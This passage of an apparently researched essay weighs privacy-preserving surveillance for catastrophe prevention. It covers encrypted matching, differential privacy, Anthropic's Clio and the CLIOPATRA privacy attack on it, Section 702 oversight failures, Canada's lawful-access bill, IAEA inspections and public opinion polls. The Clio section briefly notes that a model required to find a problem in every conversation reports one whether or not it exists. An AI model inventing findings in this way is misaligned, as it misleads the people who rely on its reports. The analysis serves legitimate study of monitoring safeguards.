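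| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | Several bodies must agree before anyone changes the list or opens a file |

Ordinary records make it difficult to limit what monitoring reveals and how the data is used. Whoever receives a copy can use it for something else, as the NSA could have done with its bulk telephone records. Records also bundle facts together, so a bartender who checks a customer's ID to confirm that she is old enough to drink also sees her name and address. An overseer who checks for abuse usually has to see the data too, so the overseer also needs oversight.

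### What the techniques do

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What people must trust | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's private data, in encrypted form | One agreed answer | That the parties don't all collude, and that they enter true data | Routine for checking passwords against leaked ones; experimental for police searches |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret and a claim about it | Proof that the claim is true | The mathematics and the software | Live in some cryptocurrencies and age checks; only proposed for surveillance |
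| Secure hardware | Encrypted data and a program | The program's output, and a signed statement of which program ran | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | Common in phones and cloud servers |
| Differential privacy | Many people's records | Statistics with random noise added | Whoever holds the raw records | Used for the 2020 US census and by Google |
| Aggregate analysis | Many conversations | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations | The company, and the AI model that leaves out personal details | In regular use at Anthropic |

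Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. Segal and colleagues apply it to a case in which the FBI caught a bank robber by collecting records of phones near three banks when they were robbed and finding the one phone that had been near all three. The FBI also collected the numbers of about 149,999 other people, and there was no established procedure to show what it did with them. With their method, several agencies would have had to cooperate to decrypt anything, and they would have decrypted only the number that matched all three robberies.

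A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without showing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks you whether they were swapped. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. The friend is then convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. A digital driving licence can use the same principle to prove that its holder is over 18 without revealing anything else.

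Secure hardware is designed to hide a program and its data even from the computer's owner. It could let outside auditors test an AI model without seeing its weights, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But in 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from the secure hardware in Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This weakness matters especially if a government owns the computer that is supposed to keep secrets from it.

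### Why hiding everyone also hides the plotter

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. In its simplest form, the rule is

chance of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

where a smaller ε means more privacy. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied this to 2.1 million conversations in which people had created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups without looking at a single image or prompt. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4 per cent more likely. They used Urania, a system that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, had tested against a less strictly protected alternative. The guarantee holds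 even if the AI model that summarises the conversations fails to remove personal details.

The same guarantee makes the system useless for finding a lone attacker. If it raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, it can raise the alarm at most 0.104 per cent of the time when one conversation reveals a plot. To catch 99 per cent of such plots at that false-alarm rate, ε would have to be at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 990. One conversation could then make a result 990 times as likely, which leaves very little privacy. Better software can't change this limit. Differential privacy can still reveal trends, such as hundreds of people suddenly asking about the same toxin, because the guarantee weakens as the group grows.

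### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another check removes any group whose description contains private information.

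Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a government with the same tool could sort a million conversations by topic for about $500.

Clio in this form can't detect an isolated case of extreme misuse or determine what a user intends, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

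The version for research has no mathematical guarantee either. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. They recovered private facts from some of them, though from far fewer when the sample was large, and concluded that several imperfect filters in a row are not enough. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described how three outside research groups had each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test does not rule out their attack. Anthropic considers such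 an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

Privacy also makes the tool's mistakes harder to find, because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will report one whether or not it exists. Such errors are tolerable in research, but in policing they would make it hard to tell a justified suspicion from an invented one.

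### Two companies and a regulator

Suppose a DNA company has 400 customers who ordered a dangerous sequence without a convincing explanation, and an AI company has 2,000 users whom its reviewers flagged for seeking suspicious help with pathogens. A regulator wants to know whether anyone is on both lists, but neither company wants to share its list. A simplified version of Segal and colleagues' method would answer the question if both companies identify customers by the same number, such as a passport number.

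The method uses locks that the parties can apply in any order. Each party picks a secret number. To lock a customer number, a party raises it to the power of its own secret number, divides by an agreed prime and keeps the remainder. For example, the customer number might be 5, the prime 23, and the secret numbers 3 for the DNA company, 7 for the AI company and 9 for the regulator.

1. The DNA company locks 5 and gets 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves 10 when divided by 23. The AI company locks 10 and gets 14, and the regulator locks 14 and gets 21.
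2. The AI company has the same customer on its own list. It locks 5 and gets 17. The DNA company locks 17 and gets 14, and the regulator locks 14 and gets 21.
3. The regulator finds 21 on both lists, so one customer is on both.

Each party shuffles the entries before passing them on, so nobody can trace a match by its position. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, so working out a customer number from a locked one is practically impossible. The parties learn how long the lists are and how many entries match, but not who anyone is. Segal and colleagues processed 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes, so 2,400 would take about ten seconds at the same speed.

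If there is a match, each of the three parties can remove its lock from that one entry, which reveals the customer's number. If any of them refuses, the entry stays locked. Segal and colleagues want agencies to refuse when a search returns many more people than expected.

A match would still be weak evidence. If the companies share 100,000 customers and their flags are unrelated, chance alone would put about eight people on both lists (400 × 2,000 ÷ 100,000). The real number would probably be higher, since both companies might flag vaccine researchers.

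The companies could also cheat. The AI company could submit a list with only one name to learn whether the DNA company had flagged that person. *PrivacyGo* (2025), which applies similar methods to advertising, warns that even the number of matches can reveal who is on a list. It proposes adding random noise and using secure hardware to check that each party follows the rules. Noise matters little to an advertiser counting thousands of customers, but here it would make it hard to tell zero matches from one. Signed records and a limit on the number of searches would work better.

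Related methods could help with DNA orders that an attacker has split between suppliers. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes how institutions can find only those items that appear in enough of their network logs, which could reveal a hacker attacking several of them at once. DNA suppliers could use the same approach to find a customer who has ordered pieces of one genome from three companies. SecureDNA, a free service that Kevin Esvelt of MIT helped found, already screens single orders by comparing them in encrypted form with an encrypted list of hazards, so the service can't read the order and the DNA company can't read the list.

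### Proving that a search was lawful

Segal and colleagues argue that the procedure for any search that touches innocent people's data should be public, even if the suspects' identities are secret. A court could authorise a search for an unnamed person, such as whoever was near all three banks in a series of robberies, under public rules while keeping the case itself secret. They also designed a way to trace a suspect's phone contacts in encrypted form. A search three steps from the suspect, the same distance the NSA was allowed to go, produced 27,000 encrypted phone numbers in under two minutes. Agencies would decrypt only the numbers that also appeared in other evidence.

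Other cryptographers want agencies to prove that they followed the rules. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) summarises several proposals. Kroll and colleagues would use secure multi-party computation to carry out warrants privately while leaving an auditable record. Goldwasser and a co-author would use zero-knowledge proofs to let the public audit secret surveillance under American intelligence law. In such a scheme, a judge could sign each warrant and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The agency would publish a proof that a signed warrant covered every record it opened. Anyone could check the proof without learning the suspect's name.

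These proofs cover only searches that go through the system. A proof about court-approved wiretaps would not have covered those the NSA carried out secretly after September 11. Encryption that required the court's key would have been a stronger barrier, but only if the telephone companies had no readable copy to hand over.

Nielsen has sketched the most ambitious version of this idea, "provably beneficial surveillance". He asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since governments have built most surveillance systems with little outside oversight, without competition, and without dividing the work among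 people with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, yet seems to have done little harm.

Apple's record only weakly supports the idea, because Apple has no police force and its restraint may be due more to the law and its customers than to the design of its systems. Nielsen doesn't say how to build a beneficial system or exactly what "beneficial" would include. His proposal is best understood as a research programme, and Segal and colleagues have shown that one part of it is feasible.

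### Which doubts are permanent

Some of the problems are engineering problems. Computing on encrypted data is slow, and running a large language model on encrypted conversations is still far too slow to scan millions of them. But a task that took an earlier version of Segal's method almost two hours took the newer version ten and a half minutes, and other methods are likely to get faster too. *Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016) points out that cryptography depends on the security of the computers that run it. Engineers can make those computers harder to break into, but never perfectly safe.

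Engineers can reduce the number of people a system identifies, but not to zero. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) observes that most protocols of this kind are fully anonymous, which is a drawback when somebody has to act on a match. In the earlier example of 300 plotters, three successive checks cut the number of innocent people flagged from 300,000 to about 30. If all three checks ran on encrypted data, those 30 would be the only innocent people whose names the police saw. But each check needs new information, so a more private search may need access to more databases.

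A secret target list will always require some trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that nobody has changed the list since last year, or that three countries approved each entry. They can't show that an entry belongs on the list, because somebody has to look at the entry and judge what it means. The problem is smaller in biology, since a government can publish the names of most of the dangerous pathogens.

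Preserving privacy is even harder when the target of monitoring is vague. The closest thing to a sniffer dog for conversations would be an AI model that runs on secure hardware, reads everything and reports only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The hardware could prove that the approved model had run, but not that it had judged correctly. By comparing Anthropic's safety filters with another model's ratings, Tamkin and colleagues found that the filters had often flagged the combat statistics of characters in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. But confirming that a person is innocent usually requires someone to read what they wrote. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but nobody can write an exact definition of a catastrophic intention for them to apply. Bostrom's freedom tag would depend almost entirely on judgements of this kind.

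People still have to choose the rules that cryptography enforces. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and note that someone could use perfectly protected data to manipulate people. The police in Xinjiang could have searched encrypted records for people who avoided their neighbours without revealing anything about anyone else. The strongest technical protection against a bad rule is to divide the keys among several bodies, any of which can refuse to unlock a record. This works only if no government controls all of them.

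## Legal and institutional safeguards against misuse of monitoring

If no government should hold every key to a monitoring system, the law must specify who else holds one and what happens to officials who break the rules. A monitoring system meant to prevent catastrophes would need at least seven safeguards, each against a different failure.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
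|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit in law | A statute lists the dangers that justify a search and bars every other use | Function creep, as with Singapore's contact-tracing data |
| Independent authorisation | Someone outside the agency, usually a judge, approves searches in advance | Officials who search on a hunch or a grudge |
| Split control | Two or more bodies must act before anyone can read the data | Capture by one leader or agency |
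| Logs and audits | The system records every search, and outsiders check the records | Misuse that nobody notices |
| Notice and appeal | People learn that the system flagged them and can contest it | Innocent people who stay under suspicion |
| Expiry dates | Powers end unless the legislature renews them | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency |
| Penalties | Officials who abuse the system lose their jobs or go to prison | Officials who know the rules and expect no consequences |

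Notifying people that they were monitored is the hardest of these safeguards to combine with stopping attacks, because it would warn a real plotter. American wiretap law lets the government wait up to 90 days after a tap ends to tell the person, and a judge can postpone the notice further. A catastrophe-prevention system could copy this, and the public could see from the number of notices how often it was wrong. But in the earlier example of 300 plotters, about 300,000 innocent people would get a letter saying that the state had suspected them of planning mass murder. Lawmakers might therefore require notice only for people whom an official had investigated.

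### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, is the best-documented test of most of these safeguards. It lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, with the help of American companies. This surveillance is targeted, since analysts must have an intelligence reason to choose each foreigner, but there are hundreds of thousands of targets, and the NSA also collects what Americans write to them. Several agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American's name, phone number or email address.

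Under Section 702, a yearly review replaces individual warrants. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes how the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the programme's purposes and procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret. The court checks how well each agency has followed the rules, considers the views of outside lawyers, and approves the programme if it finds it lawful. Its judges have life tenure, so no president can dismiss them, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. PCLOB, which examined the bulk telephone-records programme, also reviews this one, but it has no power to stop a programme.

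Section 702 seems far more useful than the telephone records were. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained NSA information collected under it. That figure measures how often officials use the information, not how many attacks it prevents.

### Improper searches by the FBI

Until 2021, when FBI employees searched several databases at once, the search included Section 702 data unless they opted out, and many searched it by accident. Others ran "batch jobs", in which one justification covers many names, and Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper batch searches between 2019 and 2021. The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers,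 raising independence questions* (2026). Advocacy groups say in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* that the FBI also improperly searched for members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

From 2018, the FBI needed a judge's order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. By September 2023 it had not asked for one, although the government had reported a few cases in which it should have.

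In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every one afterwards. The FBI searched for 119,383 American names and other identifiers in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025. In the first year under the new law, auditors found that 98.66 per cent of searches followed the rules. At that rate, about 100 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules.

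The reforms may also have stopped some searches that agents should have run. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline discouraged agents from running searches, and PCLOB's staff worried that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. Nobody has studied this systematically. Missed searches would matter much more in a system meant to stop a pandemic, where a single one could lead to millions of deaths. The 2024 law already lets agents skip advance approval when they reasonably believe that a search could help avert a threat to life, and a system for preventing catastrophes would need the same exception, with a review afterwards.

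However, FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the bureau had not formally examined why.

The high compliance rate also covers only searches the FBI identified as being for Americans. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires, but it approved another year of surveillance. According to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the government has not published the ruling, although its own 180-day deadline for reviewing it passed in September. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, argues that agencies could use such filters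 to keep searches out of the audits and the annual count. Without the ruling, outsiders can't tell how many searches this involved.

The programme's purpose has also widened, with the agreement of Congress and the court. The government added international drug trafficking to the approved subjects. The NSA also searches Section 702 data to vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States, at first only for links to terrorism and since 2024 also for links to the drug trade. The purpose limit did not prevent this function creep, but it did force officials to seek approval. The scope narrowed in one case. In 2017, after compliance problems, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and the 2024 law prohibits the practice.

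### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. In May a federal judge ruled that he had dismissed two of them illegally, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). An appeals court suspended that ruling in July. It reasoned that the president can remove such officers at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and that PCLOB's statute does not, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

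The case is still open. In November 2026 a lawyer for the two former members told the appeals court that Congress had shown it intended the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). That argument became harder to win in June, when the Supreme Court held in a different case that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). The former members may still argue that the ruling does not apply to them, because the board investigates and advises but enforces nothing.

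The board's 2026 report on Section 702 came from its staff, without a vote by a full board. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that nobody should take it seriously. That criticism goes too far for the compliance figures, which come mainly from Justice Department audits that the department's inspector general also reviewed. But it is fair to apply it to the report's judgements, such as the concern that the FBI searches too little, because no member with a different view had a say.

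### A law that expired without ending the programme

The expiry date Congress set for Section 702 passed on 12 June 2026 without a renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran federal housing agencies, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sunset clauses like this one are meant to let legislators withhold a power from people they don't trust with it.

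Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed, because the court's approval from March runs until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might start refusing to cooperate.

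Supporters of renewal want to act before the new Congress meets in January, and Senator Mark Warner says the only way to do that is to attach the renewal to a larger bill. Reformers want a separate vote on requiring a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans, and fear that adding the renewal to the annual defence bill would prevent one. An opinion piece, Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), notes that agencies can still ask the court for an order against an individual suspect even if Section 702 ends completely. Such orders are a poor substitute when analysts rely on the programme to find out who the suspects are.

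### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canada's Bill C-22 is an example of a stable democracy drafting surveillance rules without a catastrophe prompting them. The bill would let the government require providers of electronic services to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to six months. This is mass surveillance because it covers customers whom nobody suspects, although the companies would hold the records instead of the state. Providers would also have to build systems that can hand over data that police lawfully request. Police could obtain a subscriber's identity on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than the "reasonable grounds to believe" that Canadian warrants usually require. They could also demand, without a warrant, that a telecoms company confirm whether it serves someone.

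In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*, a government spokesman says Canada is the only G7 member without a lawful-access law. The government argues that police need faster access to data for crimes such as a wave of extortion threats sent over WhatsApp, and that the bill cannot force companies to build back doors. Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia objects to a "filing cabinet" of data on millions of people suspected of no crime. Natalie Campbell of the Internet Society says criminals could exploit any new way of extracting data from an encrypted system, and that AI is making them much better at it.

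The House of Commons passed the bill in June. *Midnight Madness* (Geist, 2026) describes a committee session that ran past midnight, in which members voted on amendments without debating them or making the text public. The House improved the bill by cutting the maximum retention period from a year to six months and limiting ministerial orders to two years. An independent review agency must also examine each order within 30 days, according to *Liberals dismiss 'tinfoil hat' privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (Global News). But the orders can be secret, so outside engineers may never see one that creates a security flaw.

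The Senate's national security committee made 11 amendments to the bill in November. The most important requires ministers to be satisfied that every obligation they impose on companies is necessary and proportionate. Another tightens the definition of a "systemic vulnerability", the kind of security weakness that companies need not create under the bill. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that the committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect, and refused on a tied vote to reopen the question.

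On 3 December the full Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to 6, after rejecting a clause that would have protected end-to-end encryption. Senator Tony Dean argued both that the clause would weaken police powers and that it was unnecessary, because the bill did not affect such encryption. Asked how it could be both, he replied, "I obviously believe it can." The House must now decide whether to accept the Senate's changes. The government supports eight of them but opposes the requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, asks which obligations the government wants to impose that it could not show to be necessary.

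Canada's House of Commons rushed the bill even though there was no emergency, which counts against Bostrom's hope for careful work in calm times. Canada's main protection was the Senate, which had time to read the bill, but the government may be able to undo part of the Senate's work.

### Inspectors who count material

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a monitoring system that has stayed close to its purpose for more than half a century. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check the totals against the state's records. The standard agreement between these states and the agency limits inspectors to verifying that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough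 for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy they must be able to detect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring is easier to confine to checking for nuclear weapons work because the information it collects has little other use. A camera pointed at a pool of spent fuel does not show who belongs to the political opposition. Inspectors work for the agency rather than a government, states can reject individual inspectors, and findings go to a board of 35 countries, some of them rivals. After discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency sought more access through a new agreement that each state could accept or refuse.

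The UN commission that searched Iraq for other banned weapons in the 1990s did worse at preventing misuse. It relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by governments, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission's narrow mandate did not protect it, because the staff carrying it out were employed by governments.

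Inspectors cannot monitor people in quite this way, because intentions are not a physical stock that can be declared and measured. A state can also expel its inspectors, which a citizen cannot do. The model fits benchtop DNA synthesisers, collections of live pathogens and large clusters of AI chips much better, because inspectors can count them.

Declaration and inspection could also apply to surveillance agencies. An agency could declare every database and search tool it has, and outside inspectors could look for undeclared ones. Auditors who checked only logged searches would have missed the filters that the American court objected to, but inspectors who compared the agency's software with its declaration might have found them.

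### When the government controls the safeguards

Critics object that every safeguard depends on the government it is meant to restrain. A safeguard that works only when officials respect it would fail against the authoritarian capture it exists to prevent. Critics have plenty of evidence from the United States, where one president emptied the oversight board, an unfavourable ruling stayed secret past its deadline, and collection continued after the law expired. Penalties have also been weak. Nobody went to prison for the warrantless wiretapping that President Bush authorised in 2001, and in 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped.

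Defenders of monitoring can reply that a government is not a single actor. Life-tenured judges objected to the filters, the Justice Department found the FBI's improper searches, and legislators from both parties blocked the renewal. These institutions restrained the agencies, though often late.

Splitting control of the data among several keyholders could make such restraint automatic, but only if the keyholders are independent. Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. If reading the data takes all five keys and the bodies are independent, the tyrant's chance of getting them all is one in 100,000. However, honest keyholders may respond too slowly in an emergency. If each one responds in time 95 per cent of the time, all five do so in only 77 per cent of emergencies. Requiring any three keys raises that to 99.9 per cent,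 but it also raises the tyrant's chance to about 0.9 per cent. If one president can replace all five keyholders, and is as likely as any one of them to fall under the tyrant's control, the tyrant's chance is 10 per cent however many keys there are.

A system could also be designed to stop working when one party withdraws, such as a court, a company or a foreign partner. This protects people against a tyrant but can expose them to attack. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If a worldwide system stopped whenever one country left, any country could end everyone's protection. If it carried on without that country, attackers could go there. Designers have to decide which failure they fear more, which depends on how likely they think a Type-1 vulnerability is.

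The most reliable protection is never to build the capability. A future government cannot search metadata that companies have deleted or turn on scanners that were never installed on phones. But not building it conflicts with Bostrom's timing argument. The conflict is much less severe for chokepoints such as DNA orders, because a system that screens them would be of little use to a tyrant. Governments can therefore build it early without having to trust their successors.

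### Design rules

The record supports these rules:

- Define the purpose by things that inspectors can count or acts that a court can recognise, and require a public vote to add to the list.
- Make the less intrusive search the default, and require approval before the more intrusive one. Keep an emergency exception, and have an outsider review each use of it within days.
- Let outside inspectors examine the search tools as well as the logs.
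- Give at least one key to a body whose members the head of government can't dismiss.
- End every court approval and every decryption key on the day the law expires, so that a legislature that refuses to renew a power actually ends it.
- Attach automatic consequences to deadlines. If a government does not publish a ruling on time, the power that the ruling concerns should lapse.
- Require officials to show that each kind of data is necessary before anyone collects it, because later safeguards can only limit the use of data that already exists.

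## Public willingness to trade privacy for protection

Voters help decide whether a legislature adopts a surveillance power and whether it lets one expire. Bostrom expects wide support for something like the High-tech Panopticon after "spectacular warning shots" such as the ruin of a few great cities. Without such visible events, he thinks the will to act may never appear. He also describes how society could drift into near-total surveillance without any shock, because collecting information keeps getting easier and more convenient.

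### After the attacks of September 2001

Americans became more willing to trade liberty for security after the September 11 attacks. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The share saying yes was 29 per cent in 1997, 55 per cent in mid-September 2001 and 40 per cent in 2011. The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had a similar but shorter effect, with about half saying yes just after it and about three in ten a year later.

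Gallup asked whether the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism even if they violated civil liberties, or only steps that did not violate them.

| Date | All necessary steps | Stop short of violating civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | 47% | 49% |
| September 2002 | 33% | 62% |
| 2011 | 25% | 71% |
| 2015 | 30% | 65% |

So support had fallen by a third within eight months, and it did not recover when fear rose again. In 2015 the share of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism was the highest since 2003, according to The Daily Signal. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Techdirt's *TIME/CNN Poll Shows Increasing Number Of Americans Won't Give Up Civil Liberties* (2013) reported that Americans had become less willing to give up civil liberties.

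Between November 2001 and January 2002, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,488 American adults by telephone, asking them in each question to choose between security and a particular liberty. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 66 per cent opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and email, and 77 per cent opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. But 54 per cent supported a national identity card, and 71 per cent wanted to make membership of a terrorist organisation a crime. Fewer than 1 per cent always chose security, and 8 per cent always chose liberty.

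*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) reports that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties, but that the effect depended on trust in government. The predicted share of pro-liberty answers was about half among people who felt very threatened and always trusted the government, and about 70 per cent among people who felt no threat and never trusted it. People with little trust were unwilling to trade civil liberties for security however threatened they felt.

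Davis and Silver's team repeated the survey in 2003 and 2004. Opposition to phone and email monitoring stayed between 60 and 67 per cent, while answers to Gallup's more general question swung widely. Between the second and third surveys, changes in trust predicted who changed their minds, but changes in perceived threat did not. This complicates Bostrom's first prediction. An attack frightens people, but if they blame the government for failing to prevent it, they may become less willing to give the government more power.

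None of this evidence comes from attacks on the scale Bostrom has in mind. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and no similar attack on the United States followed. If cities were being destroyed every few months, support for surveillance would probably rise further and would have no quiet period in which to fade. The polls show that one large attack did not produce majority support for monitoring everyone's communications, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a fifth attack that killed a million people.

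### Contact-tracing apps

The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to a biological attack, and researchers used it to test which features of a monitoring system people care about. They ran choice experiments, in which people choose between two versions of a product that differ at random in several features. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

Who ran the system affected public support, but the effect differed between countries. *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020) found that people in Britain preferred an app that stored data centrally with the National Health Service to one that kept it on users' phones. Reminding them about data breaches made no significant difference. *Americans' Perceptions of Privacy and Surveillance in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about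 2,000 Americans and varied six features of an app. Only storing data on phones instead of centrally had a statistically significant effect. The British result probably reflects trust in the health service, which fits what Davis and Silver found about trust in government.

In *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom*, Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that most people accepted phone tracking, and that more did so if it was explicitly time-limited and let them opt out. In *Apps Against the Spread*, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China, and found that technical malfunctions lowered acceptance of COVID-19 apps. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in the United States, though the gap may be smaller than measured because some Chinese respondents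 may have been reluctant to criticise a government app. Chinese respondents preferred apps that collected personalised data, while Germans and Americans preferred anonymity.

Far fewer people used COVID-19 contact-tracing apps than had said they would. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom et al., 2020) found that about three quarters of respondents in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States said they would probably or definitely install one. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti et al., 2021) found that about 28 per cent of the population of England and Wales regularly used the official app in late 2020.

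The Netherlands allows a closer comparison of predicted and actual adoption. In *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020) used a choice experiment with 900 people to predict 64 per cent adoption of a realistic app. They predicted 59 per cent for the worst design they considered and 66 per cent for the best, so design made little difference. Downloads of the actual Dutch app eventually equalled about a third of the population. An app can record a contact only if both people have it. If users and non-users mix at random, 64 per cent adoption would cover 41 per cent of contacts, and adoption by a third of people would cover 11 per cent.

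Many people didn't install a contact-tracing app because they didn't bother or had old phones, so low uptake doesn't necessarily mean opposition. Partial uptake was still useful. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app in England and Wales prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020. But people planning an attack would not volunteer for monitoring, so a system aimed at them has to be compulsory. Uptake in Singapore approached 80 per cent only after the government announced that people would need the app or a token to enter many public places. Surveys about a voluntary app are therefore weak evidence that people would accept a compulsory one.

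### Reporting chatbot users to the police

Polls on AI monitoring are newer and cover less. About a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) asked 4,005 Canadians whether companies such as OpenAI should have to report users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". Thirty-two per cent said yes even if the activity was only potentially illegal, 45 per cent said yes only if it was illegal, 9 per cent said no and 15 per cent weren't sure.

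The institute is right that three quarters of Canadians support required reporting, but its heading hides their main disagreement, which is over how broad the duty should be. Describing a violent scenario to a chatbot is usually legal, so the 45 per cent who backed the narrower duty may not have wanted OpenAI to report the chats it saw before the shooting. Only the 32 per cent who backed the broader duty clearly did. Support for the broader duty ranged from 17 per cent of men under 35 to 46 per cent of women 55 and over. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, so the strongest support came from people less likely to have their own chats reported.

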